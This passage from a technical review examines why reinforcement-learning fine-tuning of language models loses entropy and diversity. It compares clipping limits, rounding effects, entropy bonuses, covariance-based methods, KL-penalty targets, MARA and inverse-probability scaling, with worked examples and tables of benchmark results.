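Park and colleagues also tested the effect of clipping under AdamW. After one shared update, they made identical copies of the model and optimiser state, then changed only the clipping rule for the next update. Turning on the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 nats and turning on the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0016, both in the direction the simplified theory had predicted. This is a cleaner test than comparing full training runs, but it measures only the effect of clipping over a single update, so it does not explain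 the weak correlations that Jin and colleagues found.

Raising the upper limit does not remove what drives entropy down. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit in training with real rewards, entropy still fell, but more slowly. Verma likewise found that a higher limit only delayed collapse in the search agent. These results differ from Jin and colleagues' result, which suggests that the right limit depends on the model and the task.

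The effect on accuracy is also uneven. According to verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training software that Cui and colleagues used, a higher limit raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 21.8% to 35.6%. The model's average accuracy over seven tests rose only from 45.8% to 47.2%.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's ratio stays between 0.80 and 1.28, entropy in a given state cannot fall by more than 20% or rise by more than 28% in one round. Entropy can still collapse over many rounds, since ten falls of 20% would leave only 11% of the original. The proof's condition may also fail, because clipping does not ensure that every ratio stays within these limits.

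### Rounding errors

The number format that the software uses can change which tokens reach the limits. Common training software rounds a model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The software then calculates the ratio of new to old probability from the rounded log-probabilities:

w = exp( log π(a) − log π_old(a) )

Petrenko and colleagues prove that rounding makes this ratio too high on average. Even if the errors in the logarithms are equally likely to be positive or negative, the exponential makes a positive error raise the ratio more than a negative error of the same size lowers it. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005.

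A rewarded token therefore tends to reach the upper limit too early, and a punished token tends to reach the lower limit too late. This is like lowering both limits, the opposite of what DAPO does. Petrenko and colleagues counted clipped tokens and found that rounding increased the number at the upper limit and reduced the number at the lower one.

The average bias looks too small to explain a large effect by itself. For a token with a log-probability near −5, adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart, so rounding can change the ratio by up to about 3% in either direction. The average bias, however, is only around 0.01%. The counts of clipped tokens are therefore better evidence that rounding matters in practice than the theorem is.

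The simplest fix is to keep the model's outputs in full precision when calculating the ratio. Petrenko and colleagues used only numerical fixes to reach 79%, then the best result, on the standard test set of AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that use simulated apps. But they also studied the number format used for training as a whole, so it is unclear how much of that score came from reducing rounding errors in the ratio.

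### Collapse from noise alone

The covariance formula leaves out effects proportional to η², which are tiny in one update but can add up over many. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) calculates the next term for the natural policy gradient without clipping:

−(η²/2) · ( Var(A) + Cov(log π, A²) )

Suppose two actions are equally likely, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. Both covariances are then zero, but the variance of the advantage is 0.25, so entropy falls by about 0.00125 nats at η = 0.1. Entropy starts at its maximum in this example, so any change to the policy lowers it.

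Random sampling can also reduce entropy, even when every response gets the same reward. Huang and colleagues studied a model that repeatedly samples its own responses and trains on them, which is equivalent to giving every response a reward of 1 and subtracting no baseline. The average update is zero because ∇log π averages to zero, but each update still moves the policy towards the responses the model happened to sample.

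They prove that the expected entropy after such an update is no higher than before if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update, and strictly lower if the updates also vary. A concave function curves downwards, so random movements around a point lower its average value.

The proof does not depend on the sign of the reward. The table shows the change in entropy after one update at η = 0.1 for a policy that chooses action 1 with probability 0.7 and action 2 with probability 0.3.

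| Reward for every action | Change if the model samples action 1 | Change if it samples action 2 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0109 | +0.0235 | −0.0006 |
| −1 | +0.0104 | −0.0262 | −0.0006 |

A reward of −1 makes each sampled action less likely. Most updates punish the common action and raise entropy a little, but occasionally an update punishes the rare action, which lowers entropy by more than those gains combined. Huang and colleagues trained a language model with a reward of −1 for every response and observed the large, infrequent drops in entropy expected from this reasoning.

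The losses of entropy accumulate because each new sample comes from a policy that earlier noise has already changed. A model that learns from a fixed teacher also gets noisy updates, but later updates pull it back towards the teacher. Without a fixed target, nothing corrects the drift. The same is true when the KL penalty only pulls the policy towards its previous version.

The concavity condition is restrictive. With two actions and a softmax policy, entropy is concave in the scores only while the more likely action has a probability below about 0.82. Park and colleagues' measurements suggest that a language model's most likely token exceeds this probability at most positions, where a random update can raise expected entropy slightly. It is much harder to check whether the condition holds for whole responses, with millions of shared parameters.

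Noise also has a smaller effect than a real difference in reward, at least in these examples. A single noisy update lowers expected entropy by 0.0006 nats, compared with 0.022 when the likely action is the only one that earns a reward. Noise may matter more late in training, when differences in reward have become small.

Some indirect evidence suggests that noise contributes to the fall in entropy in ordinary reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues compared training on raw rewards with training on advantages, which vary less from sample to sample. Entropy fell more slowly with advantages, although the final training rewards were similar. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the direction of the average gradient for each prompt, so the difference is more likely to come from the noise than from the reward.

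## Which methods keep entropy up, and does higher entropy improve results?

Adaptive entropy bonuses, limits on a few influential tokens and clipping limits that respond to entropy can all keep a language model's entropy up. Most of these methods beat ordinary GRPO in the papers that introduced them. But some runs succeeded with low entropy, and some runs with very high entropy did badly. Extra entropy seems to help most on tasks where the model still has a lot to discover.

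### Why a plain bonus is hard to tune

Cui and colleagues tried an entropy bonus with four weights. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty toward the starting model also steadied entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

The size of the vocabulary helps explain why the usable range of entropy weights is so narrow. Suppose that one token is right and the other 99,999 are nonsense, each of which would reduce the expected reward by 0.1. The target distribution, π(a) ∝ exp(r(a)/τ), gives the nonsense tokens a total probability of 0.02% at τ = 0.005 and 82% at τ = 0.01. At the higher weight, the right token is still 22,000 times as likely as any single wrong one, but there are enough wrong tokens to be more likely in total. With only two actions, the same weight would be harmless,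 because the wrong action would have a probability of about 0.005%.

Long before training reaches the optimum, a model can also raise its entropy substantially by giving a little probability to nonsense tokens. Suppose it chooses between two sensible tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Changing these to 0.8 and 0.2 raises entropy by 0.18 nats. Spreading 1% of the original probability evenly over 100,000 nonsense tokens raises it by almost as much, 0.17 nats. With a 1% chance of nonsense at each token, about one in 23,000 responses of 1,000 tokens would contain none.

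In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a weight of τ = 0.005, and entropy exploded by step 40. The model's distribution over first tokens was then nearly uniform, and its responses were mostly meaningless. Entropy was high at almost every position, whereas the original model was uncertain at only a few. Jiang and colleagues suggest that one odd token makes the next harder to predict, so uncertainty builds up along the response. Cui and colleagues had found the same weight stable. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues used DAPO's higher clipping limit, which already raises entropy.

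### Adjusting the weight

The best weight also depends on how hard the training problems are. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on an easy set of school mathematics problems and on a hard set of competition problems. Increasing the weight improved test accuracy after training on the hard set and reduced it after training on the easy set. At τ = 0.1, accuracy dropped suddenly with both training sets.

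Their method, AER, therefore gives each prompt its own weight:

τ(x) = α · max(0, (c − g)/c)

Here g is the share of sampled responses to prompt x that are correct, and c is a cut-off. If c is 50%, a prompt that the model answers correctly a quarter of the time gets half the full weight α, and one it answers correctly at least half the time gets no bonus.

AER also adjusts α during training, raising it by a fixed step when average entropy is below a target and lowering it when entropy is above the target, much as soft actor-critic adjusts its temperature. The target is a fraction of the model's initial entropy. A fixed number would be less useful because initial entropy varies a lot with the model, the training data and the sampling temperature.

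### Choosing where to apply the bonus

Another repair is to keep the bonus away from nonsense tokens and unimportant positions. SIREN, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, does this in three steps:

1. At each position, it keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them and calculates their entropy. Tokens outside this set earn no bonus.
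2. In each response, it selects only the positions where this entropy is highest. These are often words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "To" or "Then".
3. It penalises the squared difference between the average entropy at these positions and its value at the start of training, so entropy that is too high costs as much as entropy that is too low.

On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.1% accuracy with SIREN, 44.5% with a plain entropy bonus at τ = 0.001 and 44.2% with no bonus. SIREN's lead was larger when the researchers took the most common answer from many samples, with accuracies of 54.6%, 49.2% and 48.7% respectively. SIREN's third step matters most. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with a plain bonus, entropy rose too far even at τ = 0.0001, and average accuracy fell to 30.6%.

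More than half of SIREN's lead over the next-best method in majority voting comes from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). Each exam has only 30 problems, and SIREN leads by two problems on each.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, select positions more gradually. They score each position by its entropy among plausible tokens and by how close the two leading candidates are, then give higher-scoring positions a larger share of the bonus. A separate penalty applies only if entropy at the important positions falls below a set fraction of its starting level. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PAEC raised majority-vote accuracy from 35.5% with GRPO to 41.6%. When they loosened the selection so that many more positions received a substantial share, accuracy fell to 36.6%. This supports being selective, though PAEC's average accuracy per response was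 only 2.4 points above GRPO's and 0.3 points above AER's.

### Adding entropy to the advantage

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, use entropy without trying to increase it. They add a term to the advantage of each token:

A_new = A + min(αH, |A|/2)

The training software treats H, the entropy at that position, as a constant, so the term changes only how strongly the model learns from each token and adds no gradient pushing the policy towards higher entropy. With α = 0.4 and an entropy of 2 nats, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.5 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.5. With an entropy of only 0.1 nats, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.04. The model therefore learns more from uncertain choices in correct responses and is penalised less for uncertain choices in wrong ones.

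Reinforcing an uncertain choice makes it less uncertain. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 nats with this method and 0.34 with the same version of GRPO without it. The method still raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 55.3% to 58.5%, and its pass@16 from 65.4% to 74.0%, compared with GRPO alone. However, the untrained model had a pass@16 of 88.8%, so the method recovered only part of what training had lost.

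Other groups have had less success with it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 43.9% to 40.7% and left that of Qwen3-8B-Base almost unchanged. Jiang and colleagues also found a slight loss.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues designed two methods around the covariance that drives entropy down. Both give each sampled token a score:

(log π(a) − average log π) · (A(a) − average A)

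The averages run over all tokens in the batch. Clip-Cov randomly selects 0.02% of all tokens from those that score between 1 and 5 and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty toward the policy that generated the responses, but only on the highest-scoring tokens, which make up 0.2% of the total for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Such a small share of tokens can affect entropy this much because the scores are very uneven. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.2% of tokens averaged 3.112. Those tokens contribute about 0.006 to the overall average, which is twice its value, so the remaining tokens must contribute a negative amount. In principle, restraining the top 0.2% is enough to make entropy rise instead of fall.

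The formula also implies that most of the highest-scoring tokens are rare tokens in wrong responses. If average entropy is 0.5 nats, a token with probability 1 has a log-probability only 0.5 above average. With eight responses, GRPO's largest advantage is about 2.6, when only one response is correct, so a likely token in a correct response can score at most 1.3. A token with a log-probability of −5 in a wrong response scores 4.5 if its advantage is −1. The main effect of both methods is therefore probably to stop training from suppressing rare tokens further.

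Several groups have since compared the two methods with methods of their own. The table gives average accuracy per response on mathematics tests. The tests differ between papers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Source | Model | Baseline | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov | Source's newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% | – |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% | – |
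| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2% | 43.0% | 44.5% | 46.1% (SIREN) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.9% | 50.1% | 45.6% | 51.1% (AER) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0% | 55.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% (AER) |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.3% | 31.6% | 31.6% | 32.7% (PAEC) |

Clip-Cov raised one model's score by nine points and lowered another's by one. Some of this difference arises because Jiang and colleagues' baseline already had DAPO's higher clipping limit, which by itself raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 46.0% to 51.3% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Every newer method also came first in its own paper's comparison, often by a small margin, so the table doesn't establish a ranking.

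Entropy bonuses and covariance methods differ in their bias, meaning how far they shift the policy that training settles on. A fixed-weight bonus shifts it permanently, while KL-Cov's penalty, like any penalty toward the previous policy, does not. Clip-Cov distorts individual updates because the tokens it leaves out are not a random sample, but the distortion disappears once every response to a prompt earns the same reward, since the advantages are then zero. These arguments only concern where training could settle, and a method without lasting bias can still fail before reaching that point.

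### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues propose two methods that respond to entropy during training. One of them, REPO, changes the advantages. In its simplest form, it subtracts a multiple of log π(a) from each token's advantage, which on average has the same effect as an entropy bonus. REPO uses no extra memory because it needs only the probability of the sampled token, whereas an exact bonus needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position.

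The version they tested most, REPO-R, rescales advantages instead:

correct response: A · (1 − ζ log π(a))

wrong response: A · (1 + ζ log π(a))

At ζ = 0.05, a token with a log-probability of −5 gets 25% more credit in a correct response and 25% less blame in a wrong one. A token with a probability of 0.9 is almost unaffected. After each round, REPO doubles ζ if entropy is below its starting level and halves it if above. If entropy stays too high, ζ becomes negative and lowers entropy.

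ADAPO starts with DAPO's clipping limits and adjusts the upper one during training. It raises this limit by a twentieth of its value when entropy is below its starting level, lowers it by a twentieth when entropy is above that level, and keeps it between 20% and 32%.

Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-32B on 90 AppWorld tasks and tested it on 168 standard tasks and 417 harder ones. They also ran RLOO, which collects new responses for every update and subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives averages over three runs.

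| Algorithm | Entropy control | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | None | 77% | 61% | −36% |
| GRPO | None | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO | Adaptive bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| GRPO | REPO-R | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | Fixed higher clipping limit | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| DAPO | ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |

RLOO's best results are 79% on the standard tasks, the record mentioned earlier, and 71% on the harder ones. Both came from numerical fixes and fresh samples, without any entropy control. Rounding errors in the probability ratio made no measurable difference to RLOO because it does not clip. The numerical fix that helped was probably switching all of training to float16, a more precise 16-bit number format.

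With entropy control, ADAPO's best results were 82% and 62%. REPO-R scored 6 to 8 points higher than GRPO, but its scores had standard deviations of 4 and 6 points over three runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Entropy control matters mainly for developers who reuse samples, which lets them generate responses and train at the same time. ADAPO came close to RLOO's average scores while doing this.

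### Does higher entropy cause better results?

The best evidence that higher entropy causes better results also comes from Petrenko and colleagues. Across their runs, test accuracy rose with the sum of entropy over training up to that point. Entropy in the last few steps mattered much less. This fits the idea that a model needs randomness while it is still finding solutions. But the sum can only grow during a run, and accuracy usually grows too, so some correlation would appear even if entropy had no effect.

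Their second experiment gives stronger evidence that higher entropy improves results. They trained Qwen-3-8B on either AIME problems or AppWorld, then continued training on the other. Models trained with GRPO lost most of their entropy on the first task and learned the second poorly, while models trained with DAPO or REPO-R kept much more and learned it better. The algorithms also differ in how they update the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the remaining entropy, but the result held in both task orders, with three runs of each algorithm.

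Other experiments, such as those in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, improved reasoning by deliberately making the model more certain. Petrenko and colleagues attribute such results to the starting model's calibration, because a model whose most likely answers are usually right gains accuracy by choosing them more often. Suppose training squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If the right answer starts at 60% and two wrong ones at 20% each, the right answer rises to 82%. If the right answer starts at 30% and the wrong ones at 50% and 20%, it falls to 24%. Such training can therefore raise average accuracy and still lower pass@k.

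*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and finds that methods with higher entropy did not consistently have higher accuracy or pass@64. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the two models scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500. With the 7-billion-parameter model, DAPO had the highest MATH500 accuracy (77.2%), but KL-Cov had a higher pass@64 (94.0%, against 92.6% for DAPO).

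Too much entropy can also go with worse results. These are Petrenko and colleagues' averages for Qwen-3-32B on AIME problems, in order of the change in entropy:

| Method | Change in entropy | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +28% | 53% | 39% |
| GRPO | +40% | 51% | 36% |
| REPO-R | +117% | 49% | 35% |
| ADAPO | +198% | 46% | 34% |
| DAPO | +519% | 43% | 31% |

Here accuracy falls steadily as entropy rises. The 4,096-token limit on responses may have penalised models that produced long, rambling answers. When Cui and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit, accuracy improved at first, then levelled off and declined. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a plain entropy bonus made entropy jump after 1,500 steps.

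The difference between tasks suggests that entropy helps more when a model must discover solutions than when it already knows them. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that Qwen-3's developers had already trained it heavily on problems like those in AIME, so further training mainly sharpened solutions it knew. On AppWorld, the same models started with a success rate below 10% and had to discover most of what they needed. Zhang and colleagues' results on easy and hard training sets suggest the same pattern. The model's earlier training also matters. Qwen 2.5 32B began at nearly 40% on AppWorld's standard tasks, and four algorithms finished within three points of each other, although RLOO lost entropy quickly and an algorithm similar to GRPO did not.

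Higher entropy therefore seems necessary for discovery but does not guarantee that the model finds anything useful. For example, Jin and colleagues' adaptive bonus kept entropy far higher but barely changed average accuracy.

### Reading an entropy curve

If entropy falls to near zero early in training, it is worth checking whether the model is still learning. The direct test is to measure the share of prompts whose sampled responses earn different rewards, because GRPO learns nothing from prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. If that share is still substantial and pass@k on new problems is steady, low entropy may need no correction. If both are falling, one of the methods above is worth trying. A model that will later be trained on another task needs a separate check, because its scores on the first task may not show whether it has become less able to learn the next one.

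A sudden rise in entropy is more urgent, because it often means that the model has started to produce nonsense. Reading some responses will usually show whether it has. Calculating entropy among plausible tokens only and looking at individual positions also helps, because an average can hide both nonsense and a loss of choice at the few places where the reasoning could branch. Even then, entropy does not show whether responses with different wording contain different solutions.

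An entropy level means little unless it is compared with the starting value from the same run. A software problem can also cause a surprising entropy curve. When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B on AppWorld with DAPO, entropy collapsed. After they fixed a rounding problem and changed the number format, it rose rapidly. The rounding had changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens.

Some failures are much easier to see in measurements other than entropy. In one Clip-Cov run in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Most updates then contained no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to restrain, and the model never recovered.

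## Can a correctly optimised policy still lose diversity?

A policy can lose diversity by reaching the exact optimum of its objective, as well as through noise, clipping and reused samples during training. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with the weak KL penalties common in language-model training, the optimal policy often puts nearly all its probability on one answer. But when several answers earn the same reward, the optimal policy gives them the same relative probabilities as the reference policy does, so a total collapse onto one of them must have another cause.

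### Comparing two answers at the optimum

The target distribution for a KL penalty, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, has the same constant Z for every answer to a prompt. Dividing one answer's probability by another's cancels Z, and taking logarithms gives

log( π_target(y₁) / π_target(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

A developer who knows the rewards and reference probabilities of two answers can therefore calculate their odds at the optimum without training anything.

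Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their rewards are 1.00 and 0.99. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the last term is 10, so the target makes the better answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. With a reward gap of 0.1, the factor is about 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two good poems exactly the same score, so the target can give one of them almost no probability because of a difference that no reader would notice. An entropy bonus has the same effect at τ = 0.001.

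When a program checks the answers, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1, so the last term disappears. Suppose the reference policy gives one correct answer a probability of 0.09, another 0.01, and all wrong answers a total of 0.90.

| | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.900 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.209 | 0.023 | 0.768 |
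| Target at β = 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Target at β = 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

With a KL penalty alone, lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones, but the odds between the common correct answer and the rare one stay at 9 to 1 in every row. Adding an entropy bonus of equal weight flattens the reference and reduces these odds to 3 to 1.

If the rarer answer has the higher reward, β determines which one is more probable under the target, as in the three-action example. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a small problem with two groups of good answers. One group had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of about −4.05 per answer, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of about −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90 = 0.132, and in training it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

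### Non-zero probabilities can still be tiny

Juneja and colleagues argue that combining an entropy bonus with a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because it guarantees every action a non-zero probability. The guarantee is correct, because moving a tiny probability ε to an unused action raises entropy by roughly ε log(1/ε), while the loss of reward is at most proportional to ε. For small enough ε, the entropy bonus outweighs the lost reward, so an optimal policy never leaves an action unused. With a KL penalty alone, the same holds for every action that the reference policy sometimes takes.

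But the theorem allows the probability to be extremely small. In the example with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, the second answer has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so 1,000 samples would include it only 4% of the time. If the reference gives two answers equal probability, one with a reward of 0 is less likely than one with a reward of 1 by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic would round its probability to zero. The policy therefore satisfies the theorem but has still collapsed in practice.

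### How much of the collapse does the target explain?

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for both. They varied β between 0.001 and 0.03 and repeated the runs with different random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, in most cases 1, which the starting model preferred.

The target does not fully explain this result. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the starting model's odds between them. Unless those odds were already extreme, a model that produces only 1 favours it far more than the target does, and a model that settled on 2 has moved in the wrong direction.

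A more likely cause is that a small β barely pulls the policy towards its target. If the target gives each of two numbers a probability of one half, a policy that always answers 1 has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from it. At β = 0.001, that policy's objective is only 0.0007 below the maximum, on a task where the reward is 1. Sampling noise can easily outweigh such a small difference. A weak penalty therefore does little to keep the policy near its target, even when equal rewards make that target reasonably varied. When the rewards are unequal, a weak penalty also makes the target itself narrow.

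### Would a forward KL penalty keep more answers?

Textbooks often describe the reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and the forward KL as "mass-covering". These labels come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. If the data form two separate clusters and the model is a single bell curve, minimising the reverse KL places the curve on one cluster, while minimising the forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated this with a model flexible enough to represent both clusters, and minimising either divergence recovered both. The choice of divergence therefore matters much less if the model can match the target. A language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, though training may still stop before it matches the target.

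A second problem with applying the intuition here is that the penalty compares the policy with the reference, not with the target, so switching to the forward KL changes the target itself. As the earlier three-action example showed, the optimum becomes β π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where c is a constant. Two answers with equal rewards have the same denominator, so their odds are again 9 to 1 for every β.

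With unequal rewards, the forward-KL target is less extreme than the reverse-KL target but can still be very concentrated. Suppose the reference policy gives a probability of 0.05 to each of two answers, with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and the remaining 0.90 to answers with zero reward. At β = 0.001, the best answer is about 200 times as likely as the second best under forward KL, compared with about 22,000 times under reverse KL. The forward-KL policy would still produce the best answer more than 99% of the time.

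A forward KL penalty also does not directly penalise answers the reference never gives. Suppose the reference always gives one answer, with a reward of 0.9, and another answer has a reward of 1. With a forward KL penalty and β = 0.05, the optimal policy gives the new answer half the time, whereas with a reverse KL penalty it never does.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, training with a forward KL penalty is not equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target. To approximately minimise a forward KL to a target, one can instead sample many answers, keep those with high rewards, and train on them as if they were human examples.

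### Experiments with other divergences

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report large practical benefits from the forward KL. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the starting model. If nearly all are correct, they treat the prompt as mastered and replace its reward with a forward KL term, which trains the model to keep giving the starting model's correct responses. They train on all other prompts with the reward alone. A second version uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average.

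Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries. It was then tested on the Bird benchmark, which matches the training data; on Spider, a different set of queries; and on mathematics. Greedy accuracy is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely next token. The mathematics column averages pass@k over six tests, with k between 8 and 64.

| Method | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
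|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

The forward and reverse KL gave almost the same results on Bird. The forward KL did better on other material, especially mathematics, where the reverse KL did worse than no penalty.

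These runs differ in more than the direction of the KL. The forward KL term trains on stored, correct responses from the starting model, and only for prompts the model had mastered. This is a form of rehearsal, similar to the replay method that d'Aliberti and colleagues found effective, and it would protect old skills whatever the loss was called.

Two further experiments help separate the effect of the divergence from that of the amount of rehearsal. Li and colleagues tried three divergences that lie between the reverse and forward KL. As these came closer to the forward KL, pass@16 rose from 69.1% to 70.4% on Bird and from 80.1% to 83.6% on Spider, though there was no steady trend in mathematics. So the divergence seems to have some effect of its own. The amount of rehearsal had a larger effect. When they applied the Jensen–Shannon term to every prompt instead of only the mastered ones,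 pass@16 reached 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but greedy accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO.

### MARA: making good answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues use the formula for the odds to design a better target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for what counts as a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, it picks the one that the reference finds most likely, called the anchor z. Every good answer y then gets the adjusted reward

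r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

Rewards below the threshold stay the same. In the earlier example, the anchor is the answer with a reference probability of 0.09. The answer with a reference probability of 0.01 gets a reward of 1 + β log 9, which is 1.22 at β = 0.1 and 1.002 at β = 0.001. The added β log 9 cancels the effect of the difference in reference probability, so the two answers are equally likely at the optimum.

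Subtracting the KL penalty from a good answer's MARA reward leaves a constant minus β log π(y). MARA is therefore an entropy bonus that applies only to good answers. This avoids the main fault of a plain entropy bonus, which is that it also rewards the model for spreading probability over nonsense.

In the task with two numbers, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still learned the required format. The results in open-ended chat were less clear. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on user requests and scored the responses with a second reward model that was not used in training. MARA with a forward KL penalty scored 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It also produced an average of 4.62 distinct kinds of answer per prompt, compared with 3.96 for GRPO, with standard errors of about 0.25. A measure of how much the answers differed in meaning was 0.193 for both methods,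 below the untrained model's 0.220.

On one task, a program that designs drug-like molecules found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules with MARA and 6,569 with the standard method. The structural variety was about the same.

MARA compares whole responses, so it does not distinguish a new solution from an old one in unusual words. A correct response gets a larger reward just for being improbable under the reference policy. The log-probabilities of long responses can differ by hundreds of nats, so much of this extra reward may go to strange wording. If the reward comes from an imperfect model, MARA also removes the penalty from rare responses that the model wrongly scored highly.

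### Inverse-probability scaling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the practice of maximising average reward. They start from the ordinary policy gradient, which changes the odds between two outcomes i and j at the rate

p(i)A(i) − p(j)A(j)

where p is an outcome's probability and A its advantage, and the rate applies to the logarithm of the odds. Two correct answers have equal advantages, but the more common one gets the larger push. Starting from probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, exact gradients with very small steps and no penalty widen the odds from 9 to 1 to about 70 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 90%, and to about 240 to 1 at 99%.

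The odds widen because of the factor p in the ordinary gradient. The natural policy gradient lacks this factor, so it leaves the odds at 9 to 1 while maximising the same average reward. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that collapse is inevitable under average reward, whatever the algorithm.

The proposed remedy cancels this factor by dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. The policy then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. The algorithm estimates the probabilities from a group of responses to the same prompt. If 9 of 16 responses reach one solution and 1 reaches another, and both solutions have a reward of 1, the rewards become 1/(9/16), or about 1.8, and 1/(1/16) = 16. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents extreme values. With a limit of 0.2, the reward for the rare solution is 5.

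Unlike MARA, this method requires a program that can recognise when two responses reach the same solution, but it gives no extra reward for wording the same solution differently. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles for which all valid solutions are known. The table gives the share of valid solutions that appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse scaling |
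|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit a set of experiments | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules that fit observed traits | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal puzzle, the share ranged from 17.6% with groups of four responses to 43.9% with groups of 16, and fell to 25.6% with groups of 32 at the same lower limit.

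On the molecule-design task that GX-Chen and colleagues also used, inverse scaling found 1,580 molecules above the stricter score threshold, compared with 418 for the standard method. But the standard method found 1,614 in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments. The set-ups may differ, so these counts provide little evidence about which repair is better.

Making probability proportional to reward can also keep too many mediocre answers. If one answer has a reward of 1 and a thousand others have rewards of 0.1 each, the best one gets a probability of only about 1%. The method therefore suits tasks where bad answers have rewards at or near zero.

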